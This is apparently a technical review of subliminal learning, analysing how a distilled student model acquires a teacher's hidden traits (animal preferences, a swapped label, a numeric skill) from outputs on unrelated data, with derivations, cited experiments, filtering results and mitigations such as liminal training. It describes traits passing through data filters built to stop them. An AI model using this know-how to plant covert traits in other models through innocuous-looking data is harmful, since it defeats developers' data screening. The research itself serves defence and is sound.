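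With enough outputs, a student can recover labels that its teacher memorised for examples the student never saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teachers to memorise randomly assigned labels, so no pattern in the data linked one label to another. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of the examples. In a small demonstration with three classes, students that saw 60% of the examples got about 50% of the rest right, compared with about 30% for students trained on the random labels themselves.

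Behrens and Zdeborová also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, as a teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. They stopped training when the teacher had memorised those sums but had not learned the general rule. At a temperature of 10, students given enough of the memorised sums answered the remaining memorised sums perfectly, but did no better than the teacher on sums the teacher had never seen. They had reproduced the teacher's function, including its mistakes. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are nearly hard, the students' performance no longer depended on which teacher they had.

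### From auxiliary outputs to digit classes

The digit experiment needs more than a small null space, because the student has to improve on ten class logits that it never trains on. The cross-task kernel $M$ links the auxiliary outputs on a noise image to the class logits on a digit, and Li and colleagues break it down into three factors.

Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations in the last hidden layer for an image $x$. The class logits are $W_z a(x)$ and the auxiliary outputs are $W_h a(x)$, where $W_z$ and $W_h$ are two separate sets of weights. Because the two sets of outputs share only the layers below, the kernel for a digit image $x_o$ and a noise image $x_u$ is

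$$M = W_z\, H\, W_h^\top, \qquad H = J_a(x_o)\, J_a(x_u)^\top$$

where $J_a$ is the Jacobian of the hidden activations. An entry of $H$ is large if a step that changes one hidden unit on the noise image also changes another (or the same) hidden unit on the digit.

The network in their experiments has a single layer of 100 hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive. In this case $H$ is simple enough to write out. Each hidden unit has its own incoming weights, so training one unit doesn't affect another, and every entry off the diagonal is zero. The diagonal entry is $x_o^\top x_u + 1$ for a unit that is active on both images, and zero for the rest. The link between one class logit and one auxiliary output is then

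$$M_{ij} = (x_o^\top x_u + 1) \sum_{k} (W_z)_{ik}\,(W_h)_{jk}$$

with the sum running over hidden units that are active on both images. Since the output weights start at random values, this sum is as likely to be negative as positive. That would make transfer a matter of luck if $M$ appeared only once, but the student's change depends on the product

$$M M^\top = W_z\, H\, W_h^\top W_h\, H^\top W_z^\top$$

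This matrix is positive semidefinite whatever the signs in $M$, so if a link flips the sign of the teacher's change in an auxiliary output, the same link flips it back when the student trains on that output.

An experiment by another group supports the part of this account about the lower layers. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, also trained digit students on noise. Transfer failed when they froze the student's first layer of weights but still occurred when they froze its output layer. Li and colleagues' freezing tests gave similar results.

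### How many auxiliary outputs does it take?

The middle of the product, $W_h^\top W_h$, has a rank no higher than the number of auxiliary outputs. Rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix preserves. With three auxiliary outputs, a step on one noise image can change the ten class logits along at most three independent directions, so it can't make any improvement that needs a fourth. Li and colleagues call this limit the ghost bottleneck, after their name for auxiliary outputs. $M$ has only ten rows, so its rank can't exceed ten, and adding outputs to raise the rank should stop helping by about ten outputs.

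Li and colleagues tested ten different numbers of auxiliary outputs between 1 and 100, with three random seeds each. They trained one set of students with a squared error on Gaussian noise (each pixel drawn from a bell curve) and another with a KL divergence on uniform noise. In both sets, accuracy rose sharply beyond one output and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Even with enough outputs to avoid a tight bottleneck, students reached only about 83% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 96%. Li and colleagues interpreted the early plateau as a sign that recognising digits depends on only a few directions in the hidden layer.

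The shape of the curve matches the rank limit, but the derivation of that limit uses a single noise image. Over many images, the student's total change is a sum of terms, each with its own $H$ and so its own directions. With enough images, even one auxiliary output could in principle supply all ten directions. Part of the steep rise at the left of the curve comes from the loss. A softmax over a single output always gives a probability of 1, so the KL divergence on one auxiliary output is always zero and the student learns nothing from it, whatever the rank.

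Zhang and Chen's results suggest that the number of outputs did not limit Li and colleagues' students to 83%. Students of Zhang and Chen's classical network, which has one hidden layer of 128 units and only six auxiliary outputs, came close to the teacher's accuracy. They trained on 102,400 noise images, which gives roughly 500,000 independent numbers for about 103,000 parameters. Kitkana and Arora's students, which averaged 55%, had about 120,000 numbers for 270,000 parameters. The experiments also differ in other ways, including depth, so this comparison is only suggestive.

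Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose last hidden layer holds 3,584 numbers at each token. Li and colleagues trained students to match a cat-loving teacher at only some places in this layer, chosen at random and fixed throughout training. Students that matched one place chose the cat in about 6% of answers, against about 3% with no bias. Matching two to five places raised this to 50 to 63%, and matching 500 raised it to about 88%, close to the teacher's 90.1%. These averages come from two random seeds. The teacher's preference came from a system prompt, so the single-step formula does not strictly apply. Still, a student trained on thousands of token positions seems able to pick up the preference from very few numbers at each.

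In soft-label distillation of a language model, the vocabulary takes the place of the auxiliary outputs. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens and hidden layers have a few thousand units, so $W_h^\top W_h$ generally has full rank. No direction then vanishes completely, but some can be much weaker than others. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck disappears, but not their conclusion that the vocabulary passes on every direction without loss. Their argument that all directions are about equally strong relies on random output weights, and a trained model's weights aren't random.

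### Why does noise work better than digits?

Li and colleagues call noise a broadband probe because, in their account, it reaches more of the network's internal features than structured images do. More precisely, they argue that noise keeps the middle factor $H$ away from zero for any digit, while structured images can leave it close to zero, in which case almost nothing passes between the two sets of outputs.

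The null space is enough to explain why a student learns so little from a constant image. However long it trains, the student has only 20 numbers to match, one for each auxiliary output in the test. Training also changes each hidden unit's incoming weights along only one direction out of 784, the direction of the image itself.

A vanishing $H$ can't explain why a student learns less from real digits than from noise, because real digits can produce larger entries in $H$ than noise does. The single-layer formula contains the inner product $x_o^\top x_u$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this product is positive for two digit images with overlapping strokes, but scatters around zero for a digit and zero-centred noise.

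The other half of Li and colleagues' explanation, that digits cover fewer directions, is more plausible. Digit images vary a lot in a few ways and very little in most others. Changes to the student's weights along those other directions hardly alter its outputs on digits, even if they are not strictly in the null space. Gradient descent therefore learns them slowly, and five passes through the data may not be enough. If so, much longer training on real digits should close some of the gap with training on noise.

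### A label swap that the student never sees

Noise images and auxiliary outputs are a favourable case because the experimenter can choose as many inputs as needed. Zhang and Chen test a harder case, where the student copies only the teacher's ordinary outputs on an ordinary task. They use MNIST as the public task and hide the trait in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in ten classes.

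1. Train a base model on both datasets, using 5,000 images from each. It has 20 logits, ten for digits and ten for clothing.
2. Make the teacher by training a copy of the base model further on both datasets, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The digit labels stay correct.
3. Start the student from the clean base model and train it to match the teacher's ten digit logits on the 5,000 digit images.
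4. Show the student test images of trousers and sandals, and count how often it gives the swapped label.

A clean model never confuses trousers with sandals, so a student that swaps them learned to do so from the teacher. Zhang and Chen divide the student's swap rate by the teacher's to get a transmission ratio, which is 0 if the student never swaps them and 1 if it swaps them as often as the teacher.

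To predict this ratio, they measure how much of the relevant parameter change the student could recover from the digit logits. Let $d$ be the difference in parameters between the teacher with swapped labels and a clean one, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the digit logits. The recoverable part is

$$d_{\text{pub}} = J^\top (J J^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} J d$$

Without the small constant λ, this would be the projection from the linear theorem, which removes everything in the null space. The constant also shrinks directions that barely affect the digit logits, and keeps the calculation stable. With $t$ as the gradient of the label-swap objective, the susceptibility is

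$$\chi = \frac{t^\top d_{\text{pub}}}{t^\top d}$$

The denominator is the first-order effect of the whole displacement on the label swap, and the numerator is the effect of the recoverable part. The ratio is near 1 if the student could acquire nearly the whole effect by matching the digit logits, and near 0 if it could acquire almost none.

In the two-parameter model, $d_{\text{pub}}$ is (0.5, −0.5). For the answer to (1, −1), χ is 1, since the student trains on that input. For the answer to (1, 0), χ is 0.5/2, or 0.25. For the answer to (0, 1), χ is −0.5. It can be negative when the recoverable part works against the trait. If $d$ and $t$ point the same way, as they do after a single gradient step by the teacher, χ lies between 0 and 1.

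Zhang and Chen compared two small convolutional networks, which scan an image with a patch-sized filter, a classical network with only four hidden units, and a simulated quantum network. The quantum network encodes an image in the state of ten quantum bits and applies a sequence of adjustable operations. Its outputs are the logarithms of the probabilities of different measurement results. Zhang and Chen first estimated χ from 16 digit images and later, for two of the models, from all 5,000:

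| Model | Parameters | χ (16 images) | χ (5,000 images) | Transmission ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 390 and 760 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| Narrow classical network | 3,240 | 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.16 |
| Quantum network | 540 | 0.73 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.05 |

The ranking by χ matches the ranking by transmission. The 5,000-image figures are also close to the transmission ratios, but the 16-image figure for the narrow network is far too low. Sixteen images give 160 outputs, which can reveal at most 160 of that network's 3,240 directions, or about 5%. For the quantum network, 160 outputs could reveal up to 30% of the directions. The 16-image estimate therefore exaggerates the difference between the two networks.

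The transmission ratios come from only five runs each for the narrow and quantum networks, and three for each convolutional network. The ± figures are standard errors, and with five runs a 95% interval for the narrow network's ratio would extend from about zero to 0.85. The experiment gives good evidence that the quantum network passes on most of the label swap and the convolutional networks almost none, but leaves the narrow network's position between them very uncertain.

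Zhang and Chen attribute the ranking to how the architectures process information. A classical network can partly separate two tasks by using different hidden units for each, while the operations in a quantum network spread every change across the whole system. The output layers may offer a simpler explanation for part of the ranking. A classical teacher could swap the two labels perfectly by exchanging the weights that feed the trouser and sandal logits. This wouldn't change any digit logit, so the displacement would lie entirely in the null space and the student would learn nothing. In the smaller convolutional network, 170 of the 390 parameters feed only the clothing logits. In the narrow network, 50 of 3,240 do, and the quantum network has no separate output weights. Gradient descent changes the other layers too, so the output layers can't explain the whole ranking. When Zhang and Chen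 widened the classical network from 4 to 128 hidden units, χ and transmission both declined, although the share of parameters reserved for clothing stayed between 1 and 2%.

The same measure was much higher with noise images. In the auxiliary-output experiment, where the trait was the ability to read digits, it was 0.93 for a classical network and 1.00 for the quantum one. More ordinary data doesn't necessarily help. The narrow network has 3,240 parameters and 5,000 digit images produce 50,000 outputs, but χ is still only 0.45. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help either. In a wider classical network with two hidden layers, Zhang and Chen found teachers that had moved a long way and reliably swapped the labels, but whose students hardly swapped them.

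Calculating χ requires the teacher's parameters and a known trait to test for. A developer can use χ to explain why a particular trait did or didn't pass to the student, but can't use it to check for an unknown trait, because there is no gradient $t$ to put into the formula.

### Related traits in language models

If only part of the teacher's change reaches the student, that part may favour a related trait over the original one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that this is common. They instructed teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and trained students from the same base model on unrelated teacher outputs such as numbers, chemical symbols or Python code. They then measured how much the student's log-probability rose for each of the 30 answers. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's log-probability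 of "green" more than that of "emerald".

Zhao and Zhong made 900 such comparisons, one for each teacher trait in 30 experimental conditions. In 678 of them, or 75.3%, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 508, an answer from the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of hues, gained more. Measuring gains in log-probability favours answers that were rare to begin with, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% counts for more than one from 10% to 50%. But they report that the pattern persists when they compare final probabilities instead.

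Some of the mixing already occurs in the teacher. For each teacher, researchers recorded how the instruction changed the model's internal activations before it began to write, then added a fraction of this change to an untrained student. This favoured similar answers to those that training favoured, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81 in twelve settings with Qwen2.5. So an instruction to love emerald already pushes the teacher somewhat toward green before any student trains on its output.

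Some preferences barely pass to the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of training task. On one of these, summarisation, a preference for whales passed to students at close to 100%, while a preference for giraffes did not pass. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested five animal preferences on paraphrased text, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Two passed strongly, two passed weakly, and one had no significant effect. The null space could explain these differences between traits, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

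## Does the argument hold over many training steps?

The theorem covers one step from the shared start, but a real student takes hundreds or thousands. Kitkana and Arora's digit students go through 60,000 noise images five times in batches of 1,024, or about 295 steps. After the first step, the student no longer has the teacher's starting parameters, so every later step uses a Jacobian evaluated at a new point. Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee these later steps stay aligned with the teacher displacement.

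Part of the proof does carry over. Let $\theta_k$ be the student's parameters after $k$ steps, $J_k$ the Jacobian there, and $d_k = \theta_T - \theta_k$ the gap that remains. Making the linear approximation around $\theta_k$ instead of the shared start gives

$$f(\theta_T) - f(\theta_k) = J_k d_k + r_k$$

where $r_k$ is again the error of the approximation. The inner product of the next squared-error step with the remaining gap is then

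$$d_k^\top \delta_k = \eta\left(\lVert J_k d_k\rVert^2 + (J_k d_k)^\top r_k\right)$$

This can't be negative if the length of $r_k$ is at most that of $J_k d_k$. In a linear model $r_k$ is always zero, so a student with a small enough learning rate never moves away from the teacher.

In a real network, the condition becomes harder to meet as training goes on. Training shrinks the difference in outputs, $J_k d_k + r_k$, but has little effect on the part of the gap in the null space. That part still contributes to $r_k$, because $r_k$ depends on the whole gap. If the outputs come to match, $J_k d_k$ and $r_k$ are equal in length and opposite in direction. By then the student's steps may no longer lead toward the teacher.

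The claim about the teacher's loss can fail even in a linear model. Suppose the teacher in the two-parameter model takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.5, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2) and reducing its loss from 4 to 2.5. The student again trains on the input (1, −1) with a learning rate of 0.1. Over the first seven steps, the teacher's loss at the student's parameters falls from 4 to 3.600. It then rises to 3.625 by the time the outputs match, although the student gets closer to the teacher at every step. The loss rises because its gradient changes as the student moves, and the inner product of that gradient with the student's gradient changes sign partway through training.

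### Gradient alignment during training

Kitkana and Arora measured this inner product at each step of the digit experiment. They calculated the distillation gradient on the current batch of noise and the trait gradient on 10,000 labelled digits held back from the teacher. They used the labels only for measurement. Across 100 runs, the inner product was positive on 78.1% of steps.

The alignment was very weak. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of 89.6 degrees. Alignment was higher early in training, when the student's cross-entropy on digits was falling fastest.

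Such a small number can still matter, because the effects of many steps add up. To first order, a plain gradient step changes the teacher's loss by

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{distill}}\rVert\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Suppose each step's cosine is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0.0075. For 78% of the draws to be positive, the standard deviation must be about 0.0097, so the sign of any one step is unreliable. Over 295 steps, however, the expected sum is 2.2 and its standard deviation is only about 0.17. Real steps aren't independent and the alignment falls over time, so this is only a rough guide to how a weak average can outweigh the noise.

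The students were trained with Adam, so the inner product of the two gradients only approximates the effect of each step on the teacher's loss. Blank and colleagues found that, in language models, the choice of optimiser may even determine whether a preference passes from teacher to student at all.

### Removing the aligned part

To test whether the weak alignment causes the student to learn digits, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the two gradients had a positive inner product, they replaced the distillation gradient with

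$$\tilde g_{\text{distill}} = g_{\text{distill}} - \frac{g_{\text{distill}}^\top g_{\text{trait}}}{\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{trait}}$$

The fraction measures how much of the trait gradient the distillation gradient contains. Subtracting that much of the trait gradient leaves a vector at right angles to it, so a small plain gradient step no longer changes the teacher's loss to first order. The subtraction was made only when the inner product was positive.

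In the earlier two-parameter example, the teacher's single step takes it to (0.5, 1), and the student is still at (0, 0).

1. The distillation gradient on the input (1, −1) is (0.5, −0.5), and the trait gradient is (−2, −4).
2. Their inner product is 1, and the squared length of the trait gradient is 20, so the fraction is 0.05.
3. The new gradient is (0.5, −0.5) − 0.05 × (−2, −4) = (0.6, −0.3).
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves to (−0.06, 0.03). Its output on the training input goes from 0 to −0.09, on the way to the teacher's −0.5. Without the projection it would have reached −0.10.
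5. The teacher's loss at the student's parameters goes from 4 to 4.004, instead of falling to 3.906.

The student in this example keeps 90% of its progress in distillation but loses all of its improvement on the teacher's task. In general, the projection preserves a fraction $\sin^2\phi$ of the first-order progress in distillation, so when $\cos\phi = 0.0075$ it removes only about 0.006%.

With the projection, the students' average accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, about the same as guessing, but Kitkana and Arora could not tell the distillation loss curve apart from the original by eye. This is strong evidence that the student learns digits through the small part of its gradient that also lowers the teacher's loss. It also shows that a student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs almost as well without learning to classify digits.

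However, the experiment does more than cancel the alignment, because it removes the shared component only on steps where it would help with digits and keeps it where it would do harm. The students' cross-entropy on digits rose markedly during training, and some of the fall in accuracy may come from the harmful steps that remained. Removing the component on every step would give a cleaner test. Adam also complicates the result because it rescales the gradient after the projection, so the student's movement may not be at right angles to the trait gradient.

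### Which terms break the one-step guarantee?

Li and colleagues tried to explain the weak alignment by extending their single-step formula to a teacher that takes many steps. The teacher's displacement is now a sum over its training steps $t$, each with its own image, gradient and Jacobian. When the student takes a step on a noise image, its class logits on a particular digit image change by roughly

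$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T \sum_t M_k\,N_{k,t}\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class logits at step $t$. $M_k$ is the cross-task kernel at the student's current parameters. $N_{k,t}$ is the corresponding link from the teacher's class logits at step $t$ to the student's auxiliary outputs. In the single-step case $N$ was the transpose of $M$, which made the product positive semidefinite. With many steps the two no longer match, and Li and colleagues split the sum into three terms:

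- **Self-alignment** covers the steps on which the teacher trained on that same digit image, calculated as if the Jacobian had not changed. It contains $M_k M_k^\top$, which is positive semidefinite at every student step.
- **Temporal drift** corrects the first term for the difference between the Jacobian at the teacher's parameters on step $t$ and at the student's current ones.
- **Cross-sample interference** covers the steps on which the teacher trained on other images.

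Li and colleagues say the last two terms act as noise with an average of zero. On this account, the terms can outweigh self-alignment on any one step, but they cancel out over many steps while self-alignment accumulates. Li and colleagues tracked a student for 1,500 steps and found that its logits moved noisily but persistently in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss. That fits their account, but they assert the zero average rather than prove it.

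The account also doesn't easily explain why the student improves on test images. The teacher never trained on the test digits, so the first two terms are empty and the entire change comes from cross-sample interference. If that term averaged to zero, the student wouldn't improve on new digits. The term probably contains much of the useful signal, because a step that helps the teacher recognise one 7 tends to help it recognise others.

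The formula also leaves out the student's own progress. It uses the teacher's full displacement from the starting point, but the student's updates depend on the gap that remains between them. The missing term opposes the pull toward the teacher and grows as the student gets closer. This may be one reason Kitkana and Arora measured more alignment early in training than later.

In language models, the effect is similarly weak in single steps and clear over many. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each training example by how much more likely its text was under a biased system prompt than under neutral ones. They then compared the scores with how far training moved the student along a direction associated with the trait. For single examples at the start of training, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the examples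 into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, it was between 0.77 and 0.85.

Those two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The second uses group averages, and averaging over many examples removes noise even if alignment never builds up during training. Liu and colleagues also prove that the movement is positive whenever the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise, but they don't show when that happens. Their teachers get the trait only from a system prompt, so the experiment can't test the theorem about shared initialisation.

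### Liminal training

If students acquire a trait mostly in the early steps, restraining them during those steps might keep the trait out. Liminal training does this by adding a penalty for departing from the base model:

$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda(t)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the output probabilities of the base model and the student on the training inputs, both at temperature $T = 2$. The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

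Kitkana and Arora applied this penalty to the auxiliary outputs in the digit experiment. It reduced the alignment between the gradients during the first pass, and the students improved more slowly on digits. As the penalty faded, the improvement sped up again. Final accuracy averaged 48.97%, compared with 55.28% without the penalty. With 100 runs in each condition, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the trait still passed to the students.

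A first-order calculation suggests why. If both parts of the loss were squared errors and the network were linear, the loss would be lowest when the student had made a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the teacher's change in outputs. That is half the change at λ = 1 and all of it at λ = 0. The penalty shortens the student's movement without changing its direction, and the student can make up the rest once the penalty is gone.

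In language models, the same method seems to work much better. Yanagisawa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Liminal Training*, fine-tuned two small Qwen models and found that they acquired the trait in a sudden spike within the first 10 to 20 steps. They report that the penalty prevented this. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The teachers preferred an animal because of a system prompt, and wrote either number sequences or worked solutions to school maths problems. The researchers then measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose, averaged over the whole of training:

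| Training data | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, average of five models | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |
| Number sequences, Qwen2.5-7B | +9.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Maths solutions, average of five models | +3.32 points | +0.85 points |
| Maths solutions, Gemma-3-4B | +13.32 points | +4.14 points |

The students still learned most of the maths. Their accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 points without it, although the penalty reduced Llama-3-8B's gain by 7.3 points. Gemma kept a sizeable part of the preference, so "prevents" overstates the method's effect even in language models.

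Kitkana and Arora suggest that liminal training may look effective because it delays the trait. But Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only during the first of three passes. This worked about as well as the gradual version, so the students evidently did not catch up during the two passes without a penalty. Applying it only during the last pass was much less effective. The language models trained on number sequences took about 340 steps in total, slightly more than the digit students, so a shorter training run doesn't explain why they didn't recover the trait.

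A further experiment shows the importance of timing more clearly. Yanagisawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write maths solutions in French, trained a small Qwen model on them, and then asked it questions in English. Without a penalty, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time, averaged over training. A penalty in only the first pass reduced this to 7.3%, close to the base model's 5.5%, while a penalty in only the last pass reduced it to 39.1%. The 7.3% average means that the student rarely answered in French even after the first-pass penalty ended. Because the French was visible in the training data, the experiment tests the penalty rather than subliminal learning.

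The calculation that explains the digit result would predict a delay in language models too, so something else must make the early steps matter more there. Yanagisawa and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism. They also found that a trait's probability often spiked and fell back during training, which doesn't look like the slow accumulation in the digit experiment. The theorem doesn't cover these prompted teachers, so this difference doesn't contradict it. But because of the difference, neither result is a good guide to how liminal training will work in the other setting.

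### How far can the teacher move?

The theorem assumes that the teacher has moved only a short distance from the shared initialisation, but a teacher that has hardly moved has learned little that could transfer to the student. Zhang and Chen examined this trade-off by varying the teacher's learning rate while keeping the student's fixed, with five runs per setting. In their classical network, the student's accuracy on digits rose at first as the teacher moved farther, because the teacher became better at the task, but fell once the teacher moved beyond a certain distance. Their quantum network showed the same pattern.

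Chauhan and Shah ran a similar test on a classical network with two hidden layers of 512 units and three auxiliary outputs. These are averages over five runs:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5% | 43.2% |
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The teacher in the last row reads digits better than the one in the second, yet its student does no better than guessing.

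Zhang and Chen attribute the decline to the failure of the linear approximation. At large distances, the Jacobian changes between the student and the teacher, and many different sets of parameters can produce similar outputs. The one-parameter model with output θ − θ² shows both effects. A student that starts at θ = 0 and trains until its output matches that of a teacher at 0.3 also ends at 0.3. A teacher at 0.7 has the same output, 0.21, so the student still stops at 0.3. If the teacher is at 1.2, its output is −0.24, and the student ends at −0.2, farther from the teacher than it began. The student's final position rises as the teacher moves out to 0.5, then falls, and eventually becomes negative.

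Chauhan and Shah describe the failure as geometric rather than as a lack of information. When the teacher was trained at a learning rate of 0.01, its auxiliary outputs still contained about 1.79 bits of information about which digit an image showed, compared with 1.84 bits at 0.0003, where transfer worked well. But these figures don't establish that the information was available to the student, because they must come from digit images, since noise has no labels, and the student saw the teacher's outputs only on noise.

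The decline may also be partly due to some students stopping training too early. Adam usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Chauhan and Shah's students trained at a learning rate of 0.001 for about as many steps as their teachers, so a teacher trained at 0.01 could move roughly ten times as far as its student. Too little training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a student that had gone part of the way in the right direction should have scored above chance. Training the students for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would help separate the two causes.

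The theorem doesn't specify how small the displacement must be, and the digit experiment suggests that it can be fairly large. In the setting that produced Chauhan and Shah's best students, training had moved the teacher's first-layer weights a distance equal to 41% of the original weight vector's length.

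## Does the argument explain language models trained on generated text?

In the best-known subliminal learning experiments, unlike the digit classifier experiment, the student trains on hard labels and the teacher usually gets its preference from a system prompt. Hard labels make the theorem's prediction noisier. The theorem doesn't apply to a prompted teacher, because prompting doesn't change its weights and so its displacement is zero.

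### From probabilities to sampled tokens

Take a single context, such as the first few numbers of a list. Let $p$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the student's, both at temperature 1. If the teacher happens to draw token $y$, the student's loss is $-\log q_y$. The gradient with respect to its logits is $q - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the drawn token and 0 for every other. Averaging over the teacher's draws gives

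$$\sum_y p_y\,(q - e_y) = q - p$$

which is the soft-label gradient. The student's Jacobian depends on the context and not on the draw, so the average update to the parameters is also the same. In a longer text, the teacher's earlier tokens form the context for its later ones, and the equality holds at each position in turn.

Single draws are noisy, as Chen and colleagues' estimate implied. Suppose there are three possible next numbers, with student probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and teacher probabilities of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. A soft-label step pushes the first logit up by an amount proportional to 0.02. On the same scale, a hard-label step pushes it up by 0.5 if the teacher draws the first number and down by 0.5 if it draws either of the others. The first logit therefore moves the wrong way in 48% of draws.

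Most experiments also train the student on a fixed set of texts several times. On later passes, the student starts to fit the particular tokens in the set, and repeating them adds no new information about the teacher's probabilities.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of target directly. They wanted a skill that no language model could have learned from its pretraining text, so they created a small neural network with four inputs, four outputs and random weights.

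1. Fine-tune a teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs.
2. Have the teacher write 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and remove any text that contains digits or words from the task's prompt.
3. Train one student on the tokens of these texts, and another on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, leaving out tokens that the filter would reject.
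4. Give both students 3,000 new inputs and ask for the small network's outputs.

The measure of success is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in the outputs that a model's answers explain. The teacher scored 0.92, and the best linear formula scored 0.27. The student trained on probabilities scored 0.38, so it had learned something about the network beyond a linear approximation. The student trained on tokens scored 0.00. Both students always answered with four whole numbers, a format the original model had used in only 3 of 3,000 answers, so the student trained on tokens had evidently picked up the teacher's format without its skill.

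On the first step, the two students' updates should be nearly equal on average, apart from the effect of tokens outside the top 32, so sampling noise is the most likely cause of the gap between the students. However, the result for probabilities is not very robust, because Dubiński and colleagues found similar but weaker effects with two other random networks.

Sampled tokens can pass on some skills. In a second experiment, the teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. Students trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy on the counting task. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. The students reached 59.8% when training was limited to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in both teacher and students. The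 original model could already count letters some of the time, which may have made this skill easier to pass on than the random network.

Preferences also seem to pass more easily through soft labels. Tang and colleagues found that their Pythia students acquired a preference in fewer steps with soft labels than with hard ones. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Their comparison is less direct because the soft-label students generated their own training texts, so the two methods differed in contexts as well as targets.

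### What a filter changes

To calculate the bias that a filter introduces, let $a_y$ be the chance that the finished text passes the filter if the next token is $y$. Among the texts that remain, the probability of that token is

$$\tilde p_y = \frac{p_y\,a_y}{\sum_z p_z\,a_z}$$

With learning rate $\eta$ and the student's Jacobian $J$ as before, the student's average step becomes

$$\eta\,J^\top(\tilde p - q) = \eta\,J^\top(p - q) + \eta\,J^\top(\tilde p - p)$$

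The first term is the pull toward the teacher. The second comes from the filter and can push the student toward the teacher or away from it. In the example with three numbers, suppose the filter rejects half the texts in which the first number comes next. The probability of that number in the remaining texts falls from 0.52 to 0.35, so training lowers the student's logit for it, even though the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

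The second term doesn't vanish when the teacher has no preference, since any student trained on text filtered to keep only well-formed lists will learn to write well-formed lists. Researchers can control for much of this effect by also training a student on filtered text from the original model.

A student may still acquire the teacher's preference even when its training data is aggressively filtered. Blank and colleagues had a second language model reject any list that could refer to cats, and their instructions to it mentioned the number 9 and the character codes for the letters in "cat". Students trained on the remaining lists still came to prefer cats.

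A filtered list of numbers never contains the word "cat", so the student learns to make that word even less likely at those positions. Any increase in the student's preference for cats must therefore come indirectly, through its other predictions. With soft labels, the student is trained on the teacher's probability for "cat" at every position, even in a text that has nothing to do with animals.

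That direct route accounts for much of the soft-label effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They trained Pythia students to match a bear-loving teacher on its ten most likely tokens at each position. The teacher put bear-related tokens in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the effect shrank drastically but did not disappear. Soft-label results can therefore exaggerate how much of a preference passes through unrelated tokens.

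### Where in the text is the signal?

In a context where the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, $p - q$ is zero and a sampled token contributes only noise. Any signal has to come from contexts where they differ. To find out which animal a teacher prefers, the student also needs contexts in which teachers with different preferences differ from one another. The average updates from a cat-loving and a dog-loving teacher differ by

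$$\eta\,J^\top(p_{\text{cat}} - p_{\text{dog}})$$

which is zero wherever the two teachers agree.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked in the text for what they called divergence tokens. Blank and colleagues describe these as positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher and a dog-loving teacher might agree on the first three numbers of a list and then favour different fourth numbers. Divergence tokens are sparse, so a student trained without them still trains on most of the teacher's text. Yet *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving them out of the student's loss eliminates the effect.

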